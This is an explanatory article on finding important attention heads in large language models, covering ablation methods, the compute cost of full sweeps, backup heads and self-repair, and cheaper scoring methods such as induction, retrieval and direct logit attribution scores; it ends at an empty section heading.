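# Finding which attention heads matter in large models when they cannot all be ablated

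## Attention heads, ablation and the cost of testing every head

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, predicts the next token. Each layer has a set of attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads. Large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 have between about 5,000 and 9,000.

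Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have found attention heads with recognisable functions, such as copying a name from earlier in a passage. Anyone who wants to explain a behaviour, remove it, or shrink a model without losing it needs to know which heads the behaviour depends on. The direct test is to remove a head while the model runs and measure what changes. Researchers have done this for every head in turn in models with about a thousand heads. But the computation required grows faster than the model, and testing combinations of heads makes it grow much faster still. Much of the evidence about heads in the largest models therefore comes from correlations and from approximations to the direct test that need less computation.

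### What a head computes

At each position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which contains several thousand numbers in a large model. It starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every head and MLP then adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out the computation inside a head in its standard form. A head has four matrices of learned weights, here called Q, K, V and O. From the stream vector xᵢ at the current position i, it computes a query, qᵢ = xᵢQ. From the vector at each position j up to and including the current one, it computes a key, kⱼ = xⱼK, and a value, vⱼ = xⱼV. Three steps follow:

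- score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query vector
- attention weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with the sum running over all the permitted positions m
- output: oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ) O

The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a head can attend to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Q and K therefore determine how much the head attends to each position, and V and O determine what information the head takes from those positions.

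Ignoring some rescaling steps, a layer with H heads first adds all their outputs to the stream, x + o¹ + o² + … + oᴴ, and then adds the output of its MLP. A researcher can therefore delete one head's term from the sum without affecting the other heads in the layer, which makes heads convenient units for experiments. But the later layers then receive a slightly different vector, so the change in the final prediction also depends on how those layers respond to the difference.

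### Removing a head and measuring the effect

Ablating a head means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current text. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) removes heads this way from OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. Zero ablation can overstate a head's importance because later layers adapt during training to what the head normally adds. A head that adds nearly the same vector to every text can look vital merely because that constant vector is missing.

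Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes what varies between texts. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that it also lowers the risk of pushing the model into internal states that never occur in normal use. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. Every replacement is then a vector the head actually produces, but it gives the model information about the wrong text.

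Replacing a head's output with zeros or with its mean can give similar results. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablated five heads important for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on grade-school word problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and by 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the spread between repeats of either experiment. They tested only one model and a small set of heads, so the result may not hold for others.

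Researchers also choose how much of a head's influence to remove. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish a full ablation from a "pattern-preserving" one, in which later heads keep their attention weights from the intact model and only the vectors they pass on change. This separates the ablated head's contribution to the content of later outputs from its influence on where later heads attend.

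In activation patching, the researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", adjusted so that their tokens line up. The researcher runs the model on the contrasting prompt (the Colosseum) and stores the output of every head, then runs it on the clean prompt (the Space Needle) with one head's output replaced by the stored one. If the preference for "Seattle" over "Rome" shrinks, that head carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. The researcher can also patch a head's output from the clean run into the contrasting one to see how much of the answer "Seattle" that head can restore. Resample ablation performs the same operation with an arbitrary second text. Patching is more specific because its prompts are matched, so everything they share, such as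 the grammar and the fact that the answer is a city, stays in place.

For ablation, Bansal and colleagues and Bair and colleagues use the same definition of a head's effect:

**effect of head h = P(M) − P(M without h)**

Here M is the intact model and P is its performance on some dataset, usually accuracy. In Bair and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B solves 78.5% of the word problems when intact and 50.4% without one particular head, so that head's effect is 28.1 percentage points. An effect near zero means the model performs about as well on this dataset without the head, at least while all the other heads remain. A negative effect means the model performs better without it.

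### In-context learning and induction heads

P stands for whatever the researcher cares about. In much of the work on heads, that is in-context learning, which is a model's improvement from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers measure it in two different ways.

One way to measure in-context learning is to give the model a few solved examples, such as English words with their French translations, and check its accuracy on a new case. Another way, which needs no task, uses the model's loss. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token beforehand, and it tends to fall as a passage goes on because the model has more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues take the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In their trained models with two or more layers, this difference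 is roughly 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th.

This second measure is already a difference, so it needs care when used in the formula for the effect. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the other heads from small attention-only models appeared to *increase* in-context learning. They attribute this to the ablation harming ordinary prediction, which leaves more for the context to make up for.

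These "other heads" contrast with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token. A single head cannot do this alone, because its attention score for a position depends only on the residual stream at that position and at the current one. The stream at "Dursley" does not at first contain the fact that "Mrs" came before, so a head in an earlier layer has to add it. To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, and look for heads that attend to the token after the earlier match and make it more likely. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot succeed merely by relying on which words are plausible.

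The compute required for ablation first became a serious obstacle when researchers asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues could ablate heads one by one in models of up to six layers. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so there they relied on evidence that they describe as mainly correlational.

### The cost of a full sweep

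A single-head sweep ablates every head in turn and evaluates the model each time. With L layers of H heads, that takes L × H evaluations, plus one of the intact model. Patching every head takes about the same amount of compute.

In a footnote, Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as O(N^1.33), where N is the number of parameters in the model. Each ablation takes compute proportional to N because the whole model has to run, and they estimate the number of heads at O(N^0.33). A model 1,000 times larger therefore needs about 10,000 times as much compute to test every head.

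That exponent looks low for their own models. They set the width of the residual stream to 128 times the number of layers, n. The parameters in a layer grow with the square of the width, so the total, N, grows as n³ and the number of layers as N^0.33. If the size of a head stays fixed, the number of heads in each layer also grows with n. The total number of heads then grows as n², or N^0.67, and the compute for a sweep as N^1.67. Their list of models supports this. The smallest full-scale model, with 13 million parameters, has 32 heads (4 layers of 8), and the largest, with 13 billion, has 1,600 (40 layers of 40). That is 50 times as many heads for 1,000 times the parameters (it would be 100 times if the heads in the largest model were not twice the size). A sweep therefore takes 50,000 times as much compute, so the published figure of 10,000 is better read as a cautious estimate.

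What would the sweep that they left out have cost? They evaluated each ablation on 10,000 examples of 512 tokens, and they had saved 14 snapshots of the 40-layer model from different points in its training. The arithmetic runs as follows:

- 1,600 heads × 10,000 examples × 14 snapshots = 224 million forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model over one text)
- 224 million passes × 512 tokens ≈ 1.15 × 10¹¹ tokens
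- 1.15 × 10¹¹ tokens × 13 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations

The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would need 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little under a year. A thousand such processors would finish in about eight hours, since the work splits into independent jobs. Layers below the ablated head give the same results as in the intact model, and reusing those results cuts the computation by about half but does not change its rate of growth.

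Testing every head in the 40-layer model would have required 22,400 ablations, fewer than the more than 50,000 that Olsson and colleagues carried out on their small models, if one head in one snapshot counts as one ablation. The problem was that each ablation would have taken about 300 times as much compute as one in a six-layer model, the largest kind in which they tested every head.

Across models from different developers, the number of heads is only loosely related to model size. In the table below, the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B come from Bair and colleagues, and those for OPT-66B from Bansal and colleagues. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a recent model small enough to run on a user's own device. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the configuration of Mistral-Large, a French model from 2024, and *GLM-5* (2026)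 lists the configurations of two large Chinese models, GLM-5 and its predecessor GLM-4.5. The last two columns are calculated, and the final one is the number of heads times twice the parameters in use, which gives the number of operations a full sweep needs per token of test text.

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Heads | Pairs of heads | Operations per token, full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
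| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 12 × 12 | 144 | 10,296 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (language part) | 28 billion | 52 × 32 | 1,664 | 1,383,616 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 14 billion | 48 × 40 | 1,920 | 1,842,240 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 64 × 72 | 4,608 | 10,614,528 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion (40 billion active) | 78 × 64 | 4,992 | 12,457,536 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
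| Mistral-Large-2407 | 123 billion | 88 × 96 | 8,448 | 35,680,128 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion active) | 92 × 96 | 8,832 | 38,997,696 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

Two features of recent models affect these counts. In many of them several heads share their K and V matrices, an arrangement that engineers call grouped-query attention. Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads in each layer and only 2 sets of keys and values. The table counts query heads, because each has its own attention weights and its own output, and a researcher can still ablate each one separately. The GLM models, for their part, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their MLP weights. The cost of a forward pass depends on the active parameters, so a sweep of GLM-5 needs less arithmetic per token than a sweep of OPT-66B, a model with less than a tenth of its parameters. (The GLM counts leave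 out one extra prediction layer in each model.)

### When a sweep is affordable

A sweep is feasible for one task, one checkpoint and a mid-sized model. Bair and colleagues ran all 1,024 single-head evaluations on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for a faster method, using samples of 100 problems each for mathematics and code. If a problem and its answer together take 500 tokens, the sweep for one task processes about 51 million tokens and needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take a little over two hours on the imaginary processor above. In practice it would take longer, because a model writes an answer one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Even so, it is thousands of times less work than the missing sweep of the 40-layer model.

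Testing heads under several conditions multiplies the compute. Bansal and colleagues studied 14 tasks, each with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt, which makes 42 conditions. Scoring each of OPT-66B's 4,608 heads separately in every condition would have taken 4,608 × 42 = 193,536 evaluations of the model, and they judged this infeasible. They did score the model's 64 feed-forward networks one by one, which took 2,688 evaluations, so the obstacle for the heads was the amount of compute. With only 100 problems of 500 tokens per condition, the same arithmetic as before gives three and a half days of processor time for one condition and about five months for all 42.

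Following heads through training multiplies the compute needed by the number of checkpoints tested, like the factor of 14 in the worked example. Long answers also increase it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes 20 times as much compute to test as one that finishes in 500.

Greater precision also multiplies the computation needed to test every head. When a model solves 78.5% of problems, a sample of 100 gives an accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 1,700 problems. Comparing the intact and ablated models is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both are tested on the same problems and much of the chance variation cancels out. Even so, a sample of 100 can reveal an effect of 28 points but not one of 1 point, and when a thousand heads are tested, some will seem to matter by chance. A sweep with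 so few problems can find the few heads with very large effects but cannot reliably rank the rest.

Testing combinations of heads takes far longer than testing single heads. A model with n heads has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10,614,528 for OPT-66B. Testing each pair on a single condition of 100 problems would take the imaginary processor about 22 years, compared with three and a half days for the single heads. Llama-3.1-8B has about 9 trillion different sets of five heads, too many to test by brute force. The usual alternative is a greedy search, which ablates every head in turn, keeps the most damaging one switched off, and repeats the sweep on the remaining heads. Bair and colleagues put five such rounds at 5,120 evaluations. However, a greedy search tries very few of the possible sets, and because its first round ablates heads one at a time, it can miss two heads that do the same job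 and compensate for each other when only one is ablated.

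## What ablating one head at a time misses

Suppose a model has to repeat a name from earlier in a passage, and either of two heads, A and B, can carry the name to the final position on its own. Ablating just one of them leaves accuracy at 100%, so a complete single-head sweep gives both heads an effect of zero. Ablating both drops accuracy to 0%. A researcher who had only the sweep would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

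Game theory offers another way to divide the credit. To find a head's Shapley value, start with every head ablated, switch the heads back on one at a time, and note how much performance improves when this head comes back. The Shapley value is the average of that improvement over every possible order. If v(S) is the model's performance with only the heads in set S active, and there are n heads, then

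**φ(h) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with h) − v(S) ]**

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain h. With two heads there are two orders. If A comes back first, it raises accuracy from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing; if B comes back first, the credit goes to B. Each head therefore gets one half.

Partial backups are more realistic. Suppose head A alone produces the behaviour in the intact model, and head B recovers 80% of the accuracy when A is ablated. Ablating one head at a time gives an effect of 0.2 for A and 0 for B, while their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4. Which numbers are better depends on the purpose. An explanation of a normal run can leave B out because B contributes nothing to it, but anyone trying to remove the behaviour has to find B too.

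Shapley values don't distinguish a pair of heads where either one suffices from a pair where the model needs both, so that losing either destroys the behaviour. Each head gets one half in both cases. Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect does distinguish them, giving 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either head suffices and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when the model needs both. Computing exact Shapley values is also infeasible, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Researchers have to sample sets of heads or estimate effects from ablations of random groups.

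*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backup head and a useless head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect, and differ only once another head is removed. No method of scoring heads in the intact model can therefore always distinguish the two.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, when they studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the difference in logit between "Mary" and "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to "Mary"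 from the end of the prompt and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads began supplying the name, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the rest did other things, such as copying the subject's name.

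Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They measured each component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token with everything else held fixed. They compared this with its total effect, which is the change in that logit when the component is removed and the later layers respond. If later layers only passed the damage on, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one, but in most layers it was smaller.

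One study ablated whole attention layers, so its numbers do not apply to single heads. Across 1,209 factual prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Part of this came from a later attention layer that raised the answer's logit more than it had before the ablation. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token and lowered it less after the ablation.

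Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Across a million tokens of text, many late heads in Pythia-1B, an open research model, showed self-repair, as did heads in other model families. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

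Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any substitute for the head. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda put this step's contribution at roughly 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the measured effect is 0.3.

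They doubt that any of this prevents researchers from finding the important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error seldom changes which ones stand out, though it can misclassify borderline heads. They also remark, without a systematic test, that induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

None of those studies measured how compensation changes with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They used the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues. In each model, they set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the answer name to zero, starting with the strongest, until the lost direct contribution reached about 0.8 logits. They then tested the result on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

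| Model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Fall in the answer's lead (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, the right name's lead grew slightly after the ablation. In the largest, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. One reason is that the small models contain heads that reduce the right name's lead, and these heads reduce it less when support for that name weakens. In the 410-million-parameter model, they normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the lead, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

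This is encouraging for anyone who plans to ablate heads in a large model, but it covers one templated task and groups of heads. The largest model also still has backups. When Gupta and colleagues held its most responsive heads at their normal output, the fall grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. They needed 34 heads to account for 90% of the helpful response in that model, and only one in Pythia-1B. Because the response is spread across so many heads, individual backups are likely to be harder to find in the larger model, even though their combined effect is smaller.

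Gong and colleagues tried to find backups directly. In their version of the GPT-2 small experiment, ablating the three name movers cut the right name's lead by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, and raised the direct contribution of the eight known backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Their method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 50% for guessing. The method takes only about twice as many evaluations as a single-head sweep, but the researcher has to know the main heads first. The ranking was also much less accurate in 12 further tests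 on several kinds of head, where its average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating influence is there all along, although the word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and in each model they found one or two MLP neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They shifted these neurons in steps from their value on a statement towards their value on its opposite, and measured how 81 later neurons and other small units responded.

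Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. A unit that switched on only after a loss would have stayed level and then risen. Of the 68, 52 moved against the disturbed neurons, offsetting part of the change. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all in the offsetting direction. The finding challenges Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is too irregular to have a single explanation. But it rests mainly on one task and on units smaller than heads, and other smooth curves might fit the responses as well as a line.

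### The replacement value

If compensation grows with the size of the disturbance, the measured effect of a head depends on what replaces its output. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which a neuron's normal value is +1, its value on the opposite statement is −1, and the midpoint, which favors neither statement, is 0. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero puts it at −4 on the scale, four times as far from neutral as the false twin's value. For a pair with values 1 and −1, zero is the midpoint, so the same ablation is neutral.

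Zero ablation can give later layers inputs they never received in training. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Pythia-160M and checked the final rescaling step on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The step amplified the remaining signal on all of those tokens with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resample ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had contributed positively to it.

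Mean ablation avoids much of this, but the result depends on which texts go into the average. In the sentences about Mary and John, one name always appears twice. A mean over such sentences would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, which the model uses to choose between the names. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that the word at a given position kept its grammatical role.

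Resample ablation is noisy because each replacement text produces a different result. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for this reason. With a balanced set of true and false statements, a mean output is close to neutral on average, but it can still cause a large shift for a pair whose two values are close together. The value of a resampled output depends on its source text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the replacement by a rule. For each component they look for the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss:

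**a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ loss of the model with the head's output set to a ]**

Zero and a fixed mean are also constants, so the optimal constant can never make the head look more important than they do on the data used to choose it. The remaining damage is the part no constant can prevent, which is a good definition of how much the model needs the head's *varying* output. Li and Janson report that ablating with the optimal constant leads to smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. However, it requires an optimisation for every head. It also doesn't solve the two-head example, because B still supplies the name whatever constant replaces A's output.

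### What the rest of the model may recompute

The result also depends on which later computations respond to the change. In a full ablation, the researcher replaces one head's output and lets everything after it run as usual. Later heads compute new queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream, so where they attend and what they copy can change.

Pattern-preserving ablation, as Olsson and colleagues used it, takes two runs. The researcher first runs the intact model and stores every head's attention weights. In the second run, the researcher sets the chosen head's output to zero and makes every other head use its stored weights. Values and MLP outputs still change. McGrath and colleagues held these fixed as well when they measured the direct effect.

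| Measurement | Later attention weights | Later values and MLP outputs | Final rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | recomputed | recomputed | recomputed |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | held at intact values | recomputed | recomputed |
| Direct effect | held | held | held |

After a second "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dursley" by using information that a head in an earlier layer wrote there. Fully ablating the earlier head removes that information, so the induction head no longer attends to "Dursley" and the prediction gets worse. Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head keeps its stored attention to "Dursley" and still copies it, so the earlier head looks almost irrelevant. The induction head shows an effect in both tests because it writes to the output itself.

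Four of the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John sentences are a similar case. They steer the name movers away from "John", and when Wang and colleagues disrupted that connection, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". A pattern-preserving sweep would miss most of what these four heads do. But it also stops later heads from compensating by changing where they attend, so it can reveal heads whose importance a full ablation would hide. A head that scores near zero in one test and high in the other is informative, and running both takes little more than twice the compute of running one.

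The names of these operations are not standardised. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablation" to mean spreading a head's attention evenly over all the positions it may attend to. The head still writes an average of the values at those positions, but it no longer attends to some more than others. A head that normally attends almost evenly would therefore hardly change.

### One head as the unit

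A sweep may find no important head either because no head matters or because many heads share the work. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, asked why a model's word probabilities match human reading times best early in training and less well later. Specialised heads, including induction heads, form at about the time of the peak. The researchers ablated each head in turn in models of up to 410 million parameters, while keeping the original attention of the other heads. Induction heads seemed to cause the decline in some models and datasets but not in others. Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that the decline could not be attributed to specific heads. They had separate support for this, because discouraging such heads from forming during training reduced the decline. The sweep alone could not have settled the question, since many heads sharing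 the work could also produce mixed or absent single-head effects.

Such sharing is common. By one attention-based criterion, Gupta and colleagues counted 98 heads that retrieve names in Pythia-410M and 389 in Pythia-12B.

A single head can also have several functions. In the Mary and John circuit, the induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the next word, and other heads use that position to rule the name out. Rushing and Nanda found that backup name movers routinely copy names in other kinds of text. Ablating a head removes all its functions at once, but the effect on one dataset reveals only the functions used on that dataset.

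For some behaviours, a head is too large a unit, or the wrong kind. A sweep of attention heads does not test MLP neurons, for example, yet in Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues removed 53% of the model's lead for the right verdict by setting one MLP neuron to its value on the opposite statement.

Muse Glimmer uses grouped-query attention, with 16 query heads sharing each set of keys and values. Ablating one head's output leaves the shared values available to the other 15, so the model may depend heavily on the information in those values even if no single head shows much effect. Ablating each group of 16 together would detect this redundancy and take 104 tests for the whole model instead of 1,664. It would still miss cases where heads in other groups or layers compensate, and a large effect wouldn't show which of the 16 heads mattered.

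## Scoring heads by what they attend to and write

A single run of the intact model produces every head's attention weights and output vector. Computing scores from these takes little extra compute, so scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B can take about a thousandth of the compute of ablating them one by one on the same texts. Researchers call these scores correlational because, without changing the model, they describe what a head does during a run but don't show whether the answer depends on it.

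### Induction scores

The test for induction heads on repeated random tokens yields two scores, one for where a head attends and one for what it writes. When a sequence consists of n random tokens and then the same n tokens again, an induction head at position n + i should attend to position i + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight on that position:

**prefix matching = (1/n) Σᵢ a(n + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to n**

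A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all permitted positions scores about 0.014.

The copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A simple version multiplies the value vector at the attended position by O, then takes the dot product of the result with the attended token's unembedding vector, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. The score is this dot product minus the average dot product for all other tokens in the vocabulary, and a clearly positive score indicates copying.

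Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a distinct subset of heads well above chance, so a researcher still has to choose a cutoff. They also hypothesize that the same heads match words that are merely similar, such as a word and its translation, but a high score on random tokens doesn't establish that. Bansal and colleagues found that in OPT-66B, heads with high induction scores overlap with those that a gradient estimate ranks as important. Other heads may matter more for learning from examples, particularly function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task.

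### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy a fact from a long document. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. One of their needles says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

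As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the position the head attends to most is inside the needle and holds that same token. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens credited to the head, then

**retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|**

A head that copies 9 of the 10 tokens in a needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 runs per model, covering three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 positions in the text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1, a cutoff that *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats as an adjustable setting. Between 3% and 6% of heads passed the 0.1 cutoff, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

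Those 600 runs process about 15 million tokens, nearly a third of the 51 million in the sweep of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 short mathematics problems. The difference looks much larger when both methods use the same long texts, because a sweep would then process about 15 billion tokens.

The copying criterion has an obvious gap. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can leave out heads that find a passage by its meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases the passage or reasons from it. The alternative score, as *DySCO* (2026) writes it, adds up the attention from every token of the question q to every token of the relevant document d:

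**QRScore(h) = Σ(i in q) Σ(j in d) aᵢⱼ**

A head's score is the total attention that the question tokens place on the document. If each of 10 question tokens places 0.3 of its attention there, the head scores 3. Computing the score takes one pass over the prompt, with no generated answer. Researchers then keep the 1–2% of heads with the highest scores. The formula leaves out the value vectors, so the score does not depend on what information the head takes from the document.

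### What a head writes toward the answer

Direct logit attribution starts from the output instead. The researcher takes the dot product of a head's output o at the final position with the unembedding vector u of the correct answer:

**direct contribution of head h = oʰ · u**

This is the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured for whole layers. To compare two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "John", the researcher takes the dot product of each head's output with the difference between the answers' unembedding vectors. The researcher needs one run per prompt and usually holds the final rescaling at its value from that run.

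Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, adapted this into a method called LOCOS for questions whose answer the model has to infer from the needle. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while its output raises the logit of "Yuki", the person the question asks about. In their illustration, a score based on attention would pick head A, which puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", over head B, which puts only 0.08 there but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki".

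LOCOS splits the direct contribution by source position, φⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼO) · u, and compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of m tokens in a context of N tokens,

**LOCOS = Σ(j in needle) φⱼ − [m / (N − m)] Σ(j outside needle) φⱼ**

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The fraction scales the second sum to a stretch of text as long as the needle. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position therefore scores zero.

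Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine the projection with a measure of how much a head contributes to the residual stream. They studied a small classifier that detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. Their influence score is

**S = Δ × C × α**

where Δ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the "attack" and "benign" logits, C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of the total over all layers. They calculate the shares from how close each contribution is to the vector it helps to form. A head with a large projection can therefore get a low score if its output is a small part of the whole.

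### Scores from the weights alone

A researcher can also look for copying without running the model on any text. Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model and U the matrix that turns vectors into logits at the end. The product EVOU then contains, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of this matrix, the score is

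**copying from weights = Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|**

A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it, and a negative eigenvalue corresponds to one that lowers them. Eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 give a score of (3 + 1 − 1)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. A score near 1 suggests that the head copies the tokens it attends to, and a score near −1 suggests that it suppresses them.

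The matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as OUEV, which is only 128 by 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Computing the smaller matrix for all 1,024 heads takes about as much arithmetic as running the model once on a 550-token text.

The result does not show where the head attends. It also relies on the assumption that the residual stream still contains the original token vectors, which becomes less accurate as earlier layers add their outputs. Olsson and colleagues had used an eigenvalue test to detect induction heads in small models without MLPs. They found analysing the weights much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens.

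### Classifiers trained on head activity

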